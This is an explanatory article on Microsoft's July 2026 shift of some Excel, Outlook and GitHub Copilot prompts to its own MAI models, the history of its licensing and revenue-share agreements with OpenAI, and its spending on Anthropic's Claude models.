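# Microsoft's move to its own MAI models and its dependence on OpenAI and Anthropic

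## What did Microsoft change in July 2026?

Microsoft depends on other companies for much of the AI in its products. Its main supplier has been OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and a second is Anthropic, the maker of Claude. On 7 July 2026, Bloomberg's *Microsoft replaces OpenAI, Anthropic with own AI in some apps* reported that Microsoft had started to replace some of the AI it gets from both companies with its own models, called MAI. According to a person familiar with the work, MAI models were by then completing tens of thousands of prompts each week in Excel and Outlook.

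The figure comes only from that person, to whom Bloomberg granted anonymity. A Microsoft spokesperson declined to comment. The same person said that Excel and Outlook had previously relied "more heavily" on OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that Microsoft reduced its use of their models without fully replacing them. Bloomberg gave no exact count and did not say which tasks the prompts involved or which MAI model handled them.

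The change affected a small share of Microsoft's overall AI use, according to Bloomberg. *Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models* (Wheatley, 2026) compares it with "many millions" of Copilot prompts a week but gives no source for that number. Microsoft (2026) provided a firmer figure for comparison on its 29 July earnings call, when it reported more than 30 million paid seats (subscriptions for one employee each) for its workplace assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. Even 100,000 prompts a week would be only one for every 300 of those seats.

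### Models, tokens and Copilot

An AI model of this kind is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called parameters. The developer sets these through training, in which the model processes an enormous amount of text and a program gradually adjusts the parameters until the output is good. Each time someone then sends the model a request, a computer uses those parameters to work out a reply, a process called inference. The developer pays for training in advance, however few people end up using the model. Inference costs money with every request, so the bill grows with the number of users and how much each of them asks.

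Models process text in tokens, small pieces that are often a short word or part of a longer one, and suppliers usually charge by the token. If someone asks Excel why sales fell in March, the question may take up a dozen tokens, but the model also needs the relevant part of the spreadsheet, which can run to thousands. A larger model generally needs more computation for each token, so the choice of model matters to a company that handles office work for millions of people. Bloomberg gave cost as Microsoft's motive. Microsoft still gets much of its AI at a discount through its partnership with OpenAI, but that arrangement will not last indefinitely.

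Copilot is Microsoft's brand for its AI assistants. Microsoft 365 Copilot works in the Office applications, and GitHub Copilot helps programmers write software. Both are products that call on separate AI models. When a user types a request into the Copilot panel in Excel, for example, Copilot's software gathers the cells that seem relevant, adds its own instructions and sends everything to a model in a data centre. It then displays the model's reply or makes the edits. The panel looks the same whichever company built the model, so a user may not notice when Microsoft replaces one model with another, and could only guess from the speed or quality of the answers.

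Campus Technology's *Microsoft Moving to Internally Developed AI Models in Office Apps* argues that smaller, cheaper models can often handle summaries, help with email and routine spreadsheet analysis without a visible difference, while complex reasoning may still need a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models available at the time. Software can choose the model automatically for each prompt, which is called routing. In a few places, the user chooses instead. In September 2025, business customers became able to switch between OpenAI and Anthropic models for research help and for building custom AI tools, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Partners With OpenAI Rival Anthropic on AI Copilot* (2025).

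Microsoft is OpenAI's and Anthropic's customer, cloud supplier, investor and competitor. It pays to use their models in Copilot and rents them computing power through Azure. Fortune (2026) put its investment in OpenAI at $13 billion, and Microsoft booked a $3.2 billion gain on its Anthropic stake in the quarter to June 2026. According to tbreak's *Microsoft is done pretending it isn't competing with its own AI partners*, Microsoft sells both companies' models through its own catalogue while offering MAI models as a cheaper alternative.

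### Microsoft AI before July 2026

Microsoft announced Microsoft AI, the division that builds the MAI models, on 19 March 2024 and did not openly present it as a rival to OpenAI. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told employees about it in a memo, *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot* (Nadella, 2024). Suleyman, who had co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and then the start-up Inflection, brought several Inflection colleagues with him, including Karén Simonyan as chief scientist. They were to work on Copilot, Microsoft's other consumer AI products and research. Another executive, Rajesh Jha, remained in charge of Copilot for the Office applications and was to work closely with Suleyman. In the same memo, Nadella called OpenAI Microsoft's "most strategic and important partnership" and promised to keep building both infrastructure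 for OpenAI's models and products on top of them.

Day (2025), in *Microsoft creates in-house AI models it believes rival OpenAI's*, reported on 7 March 2025 that Microsoft had developed a family of models called MAI and had tested how they might power parts of Copilot. They were meant to be more capable than Phi, Microsoft's existing line of smaller models. Recent test results suggested that the MAI models could compete with the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Microsoft was also working on reasoning models for more complex questions. The information about MAI came from one unnamed person. A Microsoft spokesperson said only that the company used a mix of OpenAI's models, its own and open-source ones.

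Microsoft's first releases were more modest than that report suggested. On 28 August 2025 it introduced a voice model and a text model called MAI-1-preview. Microsoft AI's *Two in-house models in support of our mission* described the text model as a tool for following instructions and answering everyday queries. Microsoft had trained it on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips and planned to try it in certain text features of Copilot over the following weeks. Less than a month later, Microsoft added Anthropic's models to its workplace Copilot. It was therefore taking on another outside supplier while trying to build a substitute for OpenAI.

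Microsoft put more emphasis on its in-house models in March 2026, when Nadella reorganised the Copilot business. GeekWire reported that Jacob Andreou, a former Snap executive, took over Copilot for both consumers and businesses, while Suleyman's role narrowed to frontier models and "superintelligence", meaning AI that would far exceed human ability. In a memo to staff, which appears in Neowin's *Microsoft reshuffles Copilot leadership as it doubles down on its superintelligence mission*, Suleyman said Microsoft would adapt the models to improve its products and that they would deliver "COGS efficiencies". COGS, or cost of goods sold, is the direct cost of delivering a product, which for an AI assistant includes inference.

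In an interview for Bloomberg's *Microsoft Aims to Create Large Cutting-Edge AI Models By 2027*, published on 2 April 2026, Suleyman said Microsoft aimed to reach the state of the art in text, images and audio by 2027 at the latest. Microsoft was already using some MAI models in its products, and on its earnings call that month it told investors that they generated images in PowerPoint and Bing. MAI models were therefore in Office before they were used for Excel and Outlook prompts, but that change mattered because OpenAI's and Anthropic's language models had done the larger share of such work.

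The largest release came on 2 June 2026, when Microsoft announced seven new models at Build, its annual conference for software developers. They were a reasoning model, a coding model, a transcription model, two image models and two voice models, counting the smaller "Flash" versions separately. The flagship, MAI-Thinking-1, was the division's first reasoning model. Microsoft (2026) described it as mid-sized, with 35 billion active parameters (those used to process each token), and stressed its low cost per token. According to Axios' *Microsoft debuts Scout agent, homegrown reasoning model* (2026), Microsoft designed it more to compete on cost than to match the most powerful models. Microsoft built the much smaller coding model, MAI-Code-1-Flash, with 5 billion active parameters, to work inside GitHub Copilot.

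In the launch post, *Building a hill-climbing machine*, Suleyman (2026) wrote that the effort was "all about long term self-sufficiency for Microsoft and our partners". This goal differs from the one he had set in April but is compatible with it. Microsoft could start at once on self-sufficiency in routine work, which requires models that are good enough and cheap to run. For the hardest work, it would need models as good as the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, and by Suleyman's own timetable those might not arrive until 2027. At the conference he also said bluntly that he wanted to reduce, and eventually eliminate, what Microsoft pays Anthropic.

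In his Build keynote, Suleyman used Excel as his example of adapting an MAI model to a single product, and said the adapted version was comparable to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (Microsoft AI, *Microsoft Build 2026*, 2026). Microsoft had therefore already disclosed in June that it had a model ready for Excel. Bloomberg's report added that such models were handling real prompts from Excel and Outlook, and roughly how many.

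### From the 7th to the 29th of July

On 23 July, sixteen days after the report, Microsoft AI's *Hill-climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* (2026) confirmed that an MAI model was live in Excel. ("Hill-climbing" is Microsoft's term for improving a model repeatedly against tests and feedback from a particular product.) The model was based on the small coding model from Build, with further training on spreadsheet work. Microsoft AI judged it to be on a par, for the most common tasks, with GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had announced on 9 July. The post also showed that MAI models had more users in GitHub Copilot than in Excel. Microsoft AI wrote that millions of developers had used MAI-Code-1-Flash in GitHub Copilot since June. Bloomberg's count, which covered Excel and Outlook prompts, does not include them.

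Microsoft's statements about Outlook that day are not quite consistent. Microsoft AI listed Outlook, PowerPoint and the general assistant Copilot Chat among the products to which it was "currently extending" the method. ITPro's *We are now seeing MAI models outperform general-purpose frontier models* reports that Nadella, in a post the same day, listed Outlook and GitHub Copilot among the services where Microsoft had already piloted the models, with "promising early results", and left Copilot Chat and PowerPoint for later. The French report *Microsoft remplace les modèles d'OpenAI et d'Anthropic au sein de GitHub Copilot* gives the same order. The most likely explanation is that some Outlook prompts were going to MAI models as a trial while work on a specialised model continued. That would fit what Bloomberg's source had said, but it would also mean that Outlook was at an earlier stage than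 Excel.

In his prepared remarks for the quarterly earnings call on 29 July, Nadella repeated the comparison with GPT-5.6 in Excel and said that the MAI model there ran at significantly lower cost. He also described a broader design in which Microsoft keeps the software around a model separate from any one family of models, so that "every model is substitutable". He added that GitHub Copilot's users still had access to the most capable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The same day, Suleyman (2026), in *Optimizing the frontier*, listed other products that now ran partly on MAI models, from PowerPoint's image tools to call-centre software. Neither man cited Outlook as an example or gave a count of Excel prompts, so the only public figure for the two applications was still the one from Bloomberg's unnamed source.

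## What do Microsoft's agreements with OpenAI give it, and when do they end?

Microsoft has a licence to use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, so it could still switch back after moving some Excel and Outlook prompts to MAI models in July 2026. But the licence was no longer exclusive. Microsoft had given up its exclusive rights in April 2026, when OpenAI also became free to sell all its products through competing cloud providers. In return, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI still pays Microsoft a share of its own revenue through 2030, up to a limit.

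The companies reached these terms after renegotiating several times. The public knows them mainly from short summaries on the companies' websites, which list rights and dates but few prices.

### The investments of 2019, 2021 and 2023

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, putting in $1 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). OpenAI was then a research organisation that needed far more computing power than it owned. Microsoft built supercomputers for it and obtained an exclusive licence to the intellectual property (IP) in OpenAI's models. Such IP includes a model's parameters, the code that runs it and the know-how behind it.

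Microsoft invested again in 2021 and a third time in January 2023, shortly after ChatGPT became popular. Microsoft (2023) described the third investment as worth several billion dollars but gave no exact amount. The company planned to use OpenAI's models throughout its consumer and business products and to sell access to them through Azure. Azure would also be the only cloud for OpenAI's research, products and API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software send prompts to a model and get answers back. OpenAI could therefore grow only as fast as Microsoft supplied it with computers.

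Microsoft reported in its annual filing that by June 2026 it had committed $13.0 billion to OpenAI and paid $11.9 billion of it. The two companies also shared certain revenue. Microsoft owed OpenAI a share when it sold OpenAI's models, and OpenAI owed Microsoft a share when it sold products such as ChatGPT subscriptions.

### January 2025: a right of first refusal

On 21 January 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that OpenAI no longer had to use Azure for all its new computing capacity. Microsoft kept a right of first refusal, which meant that OpenAI had to offer it the business first and, as Thurrott's *Microsoft Announces Changes to OpenAI’s Azure Exclusivity on New Cloud Capacity* explains, could turn to another provider if Microsoft declined. Microsoft also allowed OpenAI to build additional capacity, mainly for research and training.

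The other main terms stayed in force under a contract that ran through 2030. Microsoft could still use OpenAI's models in products such as Copilot, and each company still paid the other some of its revenue. Customers could buy access to OpenAI's API from either company, but their requests ran on Azure either way.

Nadella later gave Microsoft's side of the change in Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, held just after his Build keynote in June 2026. He said that he had not wanted to devote all of Microsoft's computing capacity to a single AI company, and that he expected both OpenAI and Anthropic to build their own capacity over time. By this account, Microsoft loosened its hold on OpenAI partly to avoid building everything OpenAI needed.

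### Why Microsoft could not pursue AGI by itself

A contract condition about artificial general intelligence (AGI) could have ended Microsoft's rights well before 2030. OpenAI had publicly defined AGI as AI that can do most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as a human. Fortune (2025) reported that until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and observers thought it might use that power to end or change Microsoft's rights. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

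A separate restriction applied to Microsoft's own research. Microsoft (2025) said that under the new agreement the companies signed in October 2025, it "can now independently pursue AGI", alone or with other companies, which implies that it could not do so before. Its summary did not quote the old clause or explain where the clause drew the line between AGI and ordinary AI development. The clause cannot have banned every language model, because Microsoft had long been releasing its small Phi models and had introduced MAI-1-preview two months before the new agreement. It more likely restricted very large general-purpose models, the kind that OpenAI itself was training.

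That would help explain why Microsoft's own models came late. MAI-Thinking-1, the flagship of the June 2026 release, appeared seven months after the restriction ended. Sweezy (2026), in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, credited the rewritten terms with freeing Microsoft to compete directly with OpenAI.

The contract is probably only part of the explanation, though. Microsoft already had the right to use OpenAI's best models, so it had less reason to spend heavily on substitutes. Computing power was also scarce. Nadella told Stratechery that Microsoft had to divide its capacity among Azure's customers, its own applications and its research, including the MAI models. When the interviewer suggested that Microsoft had become complacent by leaving too much to OpenAI, Nadella replied that there was now much more competition and that he was glad Microsoft had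 taken the chance on OpenAI when it did. He did not mention any contractual limit.

### The agreement of 28 October 2025

The new agreement extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products by two years, through 2032. The rights now covered models that OpenAI might develop after reaching AGI, subject to safety measures. OpenAI could no longer declare AGI on its own, because an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. Until the panel did so, Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights, and Azure would remain the only cloud for OpenAI's API. Microsoft said on its earnings call the next day that the exclusive rights and the revenue share would last until AGI, or through 2030 at the latest.

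Microsoft's summary included no new payment to OpenAI, but Microsoft made concessions. It supported OpenAI's plan to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, although OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services. It also gave up any claim to OpenAI's planned consumer hardware. OpenAI gained the right to release some models for anyone to download and to serve US national security customers through any cloud. It could also develop products jointly with other companies and run them anywhere, except for APIs, which had to run on Azure.

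Microsoft became free to pursue AGI, but if it used OpenAI's IP to do so before anyone had declared AGI, its models would be subject to "compute thresholds", or limits based on the amount of computing involved. Microsoft gave no figure, but wrote that the thresholds were far larger than the systems then used to train leading models. As Microsoft worded them, the limits do not seem to cover models that it trains without OpenAI's IP. This is one possible advantage of developing the MAI models from scratch, though Microsoft has not given it as a reason.

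### OpenAI's deal with Amazon

The distinction between APIs and other products became important within four months. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology*. OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its existing contract with AWS, Amazon's cloud business. AWS also became the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses to build and manage teams of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps). *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned to use two gigawatts' worth of Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip.

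Microsoft still had the exclusive right to host OpenAI's API. In a joint statement on the day of the announcement, Microsoft and OpenAI said the Amazon deal did not conflict with this right because Azure would host all stateless requests to OpenAI's models, including any that resulted from OpenAI's work with Amazon. A stateless API treats every request as new, so the customer's software has to send all the relevant history each time. OpenAI planned to offer Amazon's customers a stateful service, which keeps the history and other working data between requests.

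This distinction was hard to apply. An agent that remembers its work still has to call a model at each step, and those calls may look much like stateless ones. If they counted as stateless, Microsoft would have to run the model behind an agent service that a customer bought from Amazon. Foley writes that Microsoft "made some noises about disputing" the deal but took no legal action.

The companies also wrote in the joint statement that OpenAI's revenue-share payments had always covered its sales through other cloud providers. Microsoft therefore stood to receive part of what OpenAI earned through Amazon.

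### The amendment of 27 April 2026

The companies resolved the conflict two months later by ending Microsoft's exclusive rights. The table compares the terms Microsoft published on 27 April 2026 with those of the two previous agreements.

| | January 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | Through 2030 | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI or through 2030 | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
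| Where OpenAI can sell | API on Azure only | API on Azure only until AGI or through 2030; some other products on any cloud | All products on any cloud, but first on Azure, with exceptions |
| Azure's claim on OpenAI's new computing | Right of first refusal | No right of first refusal | "Primary cloud partner" |
| Revenue share from Microsoft to OpenAI | Yes | Yes, until AGI or through 2030 | Ended |
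| Revenue share from OpenAI to Microsoft | Yes, through 2030 | Yes, until AGI or through 2030 | Through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap, whatever OpenAI's technical progress |

According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026), Microsoft gave up exclusivity in the amendment in exchange for no longer having to share revenue from the OpenAI products it resells on its cloud. OpenAI mainly benefited because it could carry out the Amazon deal without risking a breach of contract. On the day of the announcement, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said OpenAI's models would be available within a few weeks on Bedrock, the AWS service through which customers use AI models.

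OpenAI must still launch its products on Azure before other clouds, but this priority may not be worth much. Microsoft did not say how long OpenAI must wait before offering a new product on another cloud, and the wait could be short. The requirement also does not apply if Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" provide what a product needs to run, according to Microsoft's summary. The literal reading is that both conditions must hold, but Foley and The Next Web took either one to be enough, which would make it easier for OpenAI to launch elsewhere first.

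Microsoft's shares fell about 3% on the news, according to The Next Web, which argues that exclusivity had helped Azure win business customers. Exclusivity gave Microsoft an advantage over Amazon and Google, but customers could always buy access to OpenAI's models from OpenAI directly. The Information, a technology news site, found that businesses bought more access that way than through Microsoft during the three years in which Microsoft was the only cloud provider selling the models.

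Neither company has announced the percentage that OpenAI pays or the size of the cap. SiliconANGLE, citing CNBC, puts Microsoft's share at 20%. Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports* (2026) puts the cap at $38 billion, citing one person with knowledge of the arrangement. If both figures are right, OpenAI will reach the cap after $190 billion in sales subject to the revenue share. Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* reports an estimate that the cap could save OpenAI $97 billion through 2030. Without the cap, OpenAI would pay $135 billion over that period, or 20% of $675 billion in sales. On that forecast, OpenAI would reach the cap after little more than a quarter of those sales, so Microsoft's income from the arrangement could run out well before 2030.

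In return for accepting a cap, Microsoft got payments that a declaration of AGI can no longer stop. Foley and The Next Web both conclude that the AGI clause has gone, but in its own summary Microsoft says only that technical progress will not affect the revenue share. Under the October agreement, Microsoft's licence to models and products already extended beyond AGI. Its access to OpenAI's research methods, like the payments, was due to end once the panel verified AGI, and the April summary does not mention that access.

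### What the licence is worth to Microsoft's own AI programme

In the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft kept its rights to the architecture (internal design) and weights (parameters) of OpenAI's models, as well as the code for inference (running the models) and fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). It can therefore run a copy of an OpenAI model in its own data centres, examine how it is built and adapt it to a product such as Excel. Most businesses that use OpenAI's models can only send them prompts and read the answers.

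Microsoft already does some of this. On its April 2026 earnings call, it said it was "innovating on OpenAI IP" to improve its products' test results and lower their direct cost. Nadella told Stratechery in June that Microsoft gets some of its performance gains by using OpenAI's IP in training, a form of distillation. He also described Microsoft as having two sets of frontier models, its own and OpenAI's, which it can compare on the same tests. Microsoft can switch to an MAI model if it does a job as well as an OpenAI model and costs less to run, and can otherwise keep using OpenAI's.

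Microsoft's access to OpenAI's methods may end sooner than its access to the models. The October agreement defined "research" as a separate category of IP, covering the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models and any models intended only for research or internal use. Microsoft's rights to this research were to last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. After that, Microsoft would still receive the finished models for at least two more years but would have no right to learn how OpenAI had made them. The research rights may be more valuable than the model rights to a division that is still learning to train frontier models.

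Even with its licence to OpenAI's models, Microsoft needs its own for part of what it wants to sell. Nadella said that Microsoft wanted models with a "clean lineage", built from the ground up without distillation, so that it could license them to other businesses and let those businesses keep training them on their own data. He agreed with the interviewer that customers could get this deeper customisation only with MAI models. He did not say whether the contract with OpenAI forbids it or something else prevents it.

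### What Microsoft pays for OpenAI's models in Copilot

Neowin's *Microsoft Q3 2026 Earnings* quotes Nadella telling investors, two days after the April amendment, that Microsoft had a frontier model "royalty-free", with IP rights until 2032, and that "we fully plan to exploit it". Directions on Microsoft (2026), an advisory firm that follows the company, says "royalty-free" refers to the end of Microsoft's revenue-share payments.

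This does not settle what Microsoft pays, if anything, when Copilot uses an OpenAI model. Bloomberg Law describes the old revenue share as a charge on OpenAI products that Microsoft resold through its cloud. Copilot subscriptions are Microsoft's own product, and the companies' summaries do not specify whether they were ever subject to that charge. Bloomberg reported a discount in July, which would normally mean that Microsoft pays a reduced price rather than nothing. In his Stratechery interview, Nadella also called Microsoft an OpenAI customer through 2032, so it may still buy some services on top of the licence.

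Microsoft's accounts do not provide the answer. Its annual filing puts the money coming in from OpenAI at $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026, a single figure that combines Azure purchases with revenue-share payments. The same passage lists no payments from Microsoft to OpenAI.

Even with a free licence, Microsoft has to pay for the chips and electricity that run OpenAI's models. If Nadella's description covers Copilot, replacing an OpenAI model with a smaller MAI model saves Microsoft computing costs but no licence fees. The switch could save more after 2032, when Microsoft might have to pay OpenAI's full price.

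### Microsoft's bargaining position as 2032 approaches

Bloomberg's July report stressed that the discount on OpenAI's models is temporary. When the Stratechery interviewer said the clock was ticking on Microsoft's access, Nadella agreed and said "there's five years of it". A licence lasting until the end of 2032 would have had about six and a half years left then. Nadella may have been rounding down, or allowing for the research rights that end earlier.

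If Microsoft wants OpenAI's models after 2032, it will have to negotiate a new price, and the most it should be willing to pay depends on its alternatives. If Copilot still relied on OpenAI for most of its work, OpenAI could ask for nearly as much as losing its models would cost Microsoft. Microsoft could refuse a high price if MAI models handled the routine prompts and other suppliers could take on the difficult ones. An MAI model in Excel therefore has some value as preparation for that negotiation, even if it saves little money today. Microsoft has to start early because it needs time to train the models, adapt them to each product and show that customers accept them.

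Microsoft has already used some of its bargaining power. In 2025 OpenAI wanted Microsoft's support for changing its corporate structure, and Microsoft obtained two more years of IP rights in the same agreement. In 2026 OpenAI wanted to sell through other clouds, and Microsoft ended its revenue-share payments. Microsoft cannot trade either concession again. OpenAI also has Amazon as an investor and several cloud companies to choose from.

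The companies still have strong reasons to reach a deal. Microsoft owns roughly a quarter of OpenAI, and OpenAI is one of Microsoft's largest customers. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought in $10 billion of revenue for Microsoft in the quarter to September 2026. Competition among AI developers may also limit what OpenAI can charge. David Berry, an analyst at Directions on Microsoft, told Foley that Microsoft can now choose the best models from any developer, while OpenAI has to be the best to attract cloud providers. His argument depends on several companies still offering comparable models in 2032. If one or two developers pulled far ahead, Microsoft would need either a deal with them or a model of its own nearly as good.

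The published terms do not include an option to renew the licence, and they leave open whether Microsoft could keep running the OpenAI models it already has when 2032 ends or would have to remove them from its products. More details may emerge if OpenAI goes public. It has filed for an initial public offering, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, and a public prospectus would normally describe a company's most important contracts.

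## What does Microsoft buy from Anthropic?

Microsoft buys access to Claude, Anthropic's family of models, and builds it into several of its products. Its rights to Claude appear much weaker than its rights to OpenAI's models. Microsoft can run its own copies of OpenAI's models through 2032, but neither Microsoft nor Anthropic has announced a comparable licence for Claude. Microsoft pays Anthropic for use instead, and one report in January 2026 put the bill at nearly $500 million a year.

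### How Claude entered Copilot

Claude first reached Microsoft's customers through programming, one of its strongest uses. GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary that hosts software projects, began adding Claude to GitHub Copilot in 2024, according to *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026), an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Copilot lets users and companies choose among Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini, so they can easily switch from Claude if another model is better or cheaper.

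Microsoft 365 Copilot followed in September 2025. Directions on Microsoft (2026) names three features that offer models from more than one supplier. Researcher researches a question and writes up the results, Copilot Studio lets companies build their own agents, and "agentic editing" lets a model make a series of changes to an Office document by itself. All three involve work in several steps, where an early mistake can spoil the later ones, so a more capable model helps more there than in summarising a short email. This is probably why Microsoft was willing to pay for a second supplier.

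The Decoder suggests in *Despite OpenAI partnership, Microsoft is one of Anthropic's biggest customers* that Microsoft also used Claude to strengthen its bargaining position with OpenAI. The timing is consistent with this, since Microsoft added Claude to its workplace assistant about a month before it signed the October 2025 agreement with OpenAI.

Microsoft made Claude much more widely available on 7 January 2026. Duprey (2026), in *Is Microsoft’s $500 Million AI Pivot to Anthropic an Admission of Failure?*, writes that the change covered most business customers, but not those in certain regions such as the EU and the UK. In the same month Anthropic became a "subprocessor" to Microsoft, meaning a company that handles customers' data on Microsoft's behalf. When Claude answers a Copilot prompt, Anthropic may therefore process the contents of the customer's email or spreadsheet. With an OpenAI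 model, Microsoft can do this processing itself. Anthropic rents computers from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the request could run in any of the three companies' data centres.

A Microsoft 365 Copilot licence includes Claude at no extra charge. Microsoft receives the same monthly fee however much an employee uses Claude, but its costs rise with each request. Directions on Microsoft expects the second supplier to increase Microsoft's operating expenses and thinks Microsoft may respond by basing part of its price on usage.

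Microsoft relied on Anthropic most heavily for Copilot Cowork, an agent for longer office tasks that the two companies first built together. In a June 2026 interview, Nadella and Ben Thompson of Stratechery misunderstood each other over whether Cowork could use other companies' models. Thompson then checked and found no documentation of Cowork running on anything but Anthropic's models. Cowork users at that time apparently couldn't switch to another model, as programmers could in GitHub Copilot if they lost Claude.

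### How large is the bill?

The usual estimate of Microsoft's spending on Anthropic's models for its own products is nearly $500 million a year. It comes from The Information, which reported, citing one person with direct knowledge, that Microsoft "was recently on pace" to spend that much. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Spending on Anthropic Approaches $500 Million a Year* dates the report to 14 January 2026.

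The number may have been out of date when it appeared. AI CERTs, a certification company whose account is second-hand, says it was extrapolated from a single month, July 2025, when Microsoft paid Anthropic more than $40 million. At that rate, a year would come to more than $480 million. Claude was not yet in Microsoft 365 Copilot that month, so most of the money probably went on GitHub Copilot. If the account is right, Microsoft was likely spending more by January, when Claude was also in Office.

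Anthropic filed the prospectus for its share offering on 26 October 2026. *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) reports that two unnamed customers each accounted for 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) puts that year's revenue at $4.585 billion, so each of the two spent about $550 million. Some investors had earlier guessed that Anthropic's two largest customers were GitHub Copilot and Cursor, a rival coding tool. The $550 million figure is close enough to the January estimate to make Microsoft a plausible candidate, but it does not prove that Microsoft is one of the two.

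The prospectus puts only an upper limit on Microsoft's spending in 2026. McEachran writes that no customer accounted for more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue from January to September, but the results in the filing seem to end in June. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the six months to June, so Microsoft could have spent at most about $1.6 billion. At the rate in the January estimate, Microsoft would have spent $250 million in half a year, and it could have spent six times that without reaching 10%.

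The limit probably applies to what Microsoft uses itself, not to the Claude models it sells to others. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic regards cloud companies as distribution channels. If a business buys a dollar's worth of Claude through Azure, Anthropic records the whole dollar as revenue and Microsoft's cut as a sales cost. When a business buys OpenAI's models through Azure, OpenAI treats Microsoft as the main provider and records only its own share, about 20 cents on the dollar.

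### Microsoft as a distributor of Claude

Microsoft sells Claude to its cloud customers through Foundry, its catalogue of AI models. It also told Azure's sales staff that sales of Anthropic's models would count towards their quotas, just as sales of Microsoft's own software do. The Decoder calls this unusual, because products from other companies typically bring Azure less revenue.

Anthropic presents the arrangement as a strength. In a confidential draft of its prospectus, which Reuters obtained in September, it wrote that the sales networks of Amazon, Google and Microsoft gave Claude a reach that no single organisation could easily match (summarised in Chinese by 龙 in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*). Amazon and Google were much more important channels than Microsoft in 2025, when 47% of Anthropic's revenue passed through their clouds and they kept about 16 cents of each dollar. Those figures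 exclude Microsoft, which began selling Claude only late in the year.

Anthropic also acknowledged conflicts of interest with cloud companies. They can see its prices and commercial terms, and it warned that this could influence how much computing power they give it and how hard they promote its models. Anthropic was writing about its cloud partners in general, but Microsoft has an obvious reason to use this information, since it can price its MAI models based on what customers will pay for Claude.

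Most of Anthropic's large customers have no long-term contract and can cut their spending at any time, according to the draft. If Microsoft buys on similar terms, it can move work from Claude to MAI models as soon as those are good enough, but it has no long-term guarantee of price or supply.

### The aim to "eliminate" the cost

In a Bloomberg interview during the week of the Build conference in June 2026, Suleyman called Anthropic "extremely expensive" and said many people were urgently looking for alternatives. He added that Microsoft paid Anthropic a lot of money, "so our goal is to reduce and ultimately eliminate that cost".

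List prices support the first part of his complaint. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in July that Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5, then its leading general model. OpenAI charged $5 and $30 for GPT-5.5. A request with 10,000 input tokens of spreadsheet and instructions and 1,000 output tokens would cost 15 cents with Fable 5, 8 cents with GPT-5.5, and about half a cent with V4-Pro, a budget model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A customer as large as Microsoft may well get a discount, but an agent can make dozens of such requests to finish one task.

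Microsoft was already cutting its own costs in May by cancelling licences for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, Fortune (2026) reported. The cancellations did not affect the companies' wider deal, under which Microsoft is investing up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Anthropic has committed to buying $30 billion of Azure capacity. Other companies also had trouble with AI bills. Uber used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, then capped spending at $1,500 a month per employee for each tool, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI chief says the company wants to “eliminate” what it pays*.

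Whether Microsoft can do without Claude is less certain. At Build, Microsoft said that MAI-Thinking-1 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on a widely used coding benchmark at a lower price. That result may not carry over to everyday programming, and Opus 4.6 was no longer Anthropic's best model. Its successor, Claude Opus 4.7, came out in April. A week after Build, Anthropic released Fable 5, which it described as more capable than any model it had previously made generally available.

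The evidence from real use is about cheaper models. In July Suleyman compared MAI-Code-1-Flash with Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, in Microsoft's code editor, VS Code. Programmers accepted code from the MAI model 10% more often, and the model typically used 10% fewer tokens. Microsoft therefore has a good case for replacing Haiku. It would probably save more by replacing Anthropic's larger models, which cost more per token, but the comparison didn't include them.

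Microsoft also kept offering Claude in GitHub Copilot and continued to add new Claude models after July. This need not contradict Suleyman, who set no date for eliminating the cost. Microsoft could stop automatically assigning work to Claude and still let customers select it. Customers who paid by the token would cover the cost of Claude themselves. Eliminating the cost is harder to reconcile with offering Claude in products with a fixed monthly price, where more use of Claude reduces Microsoft's margin.

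### The loss of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

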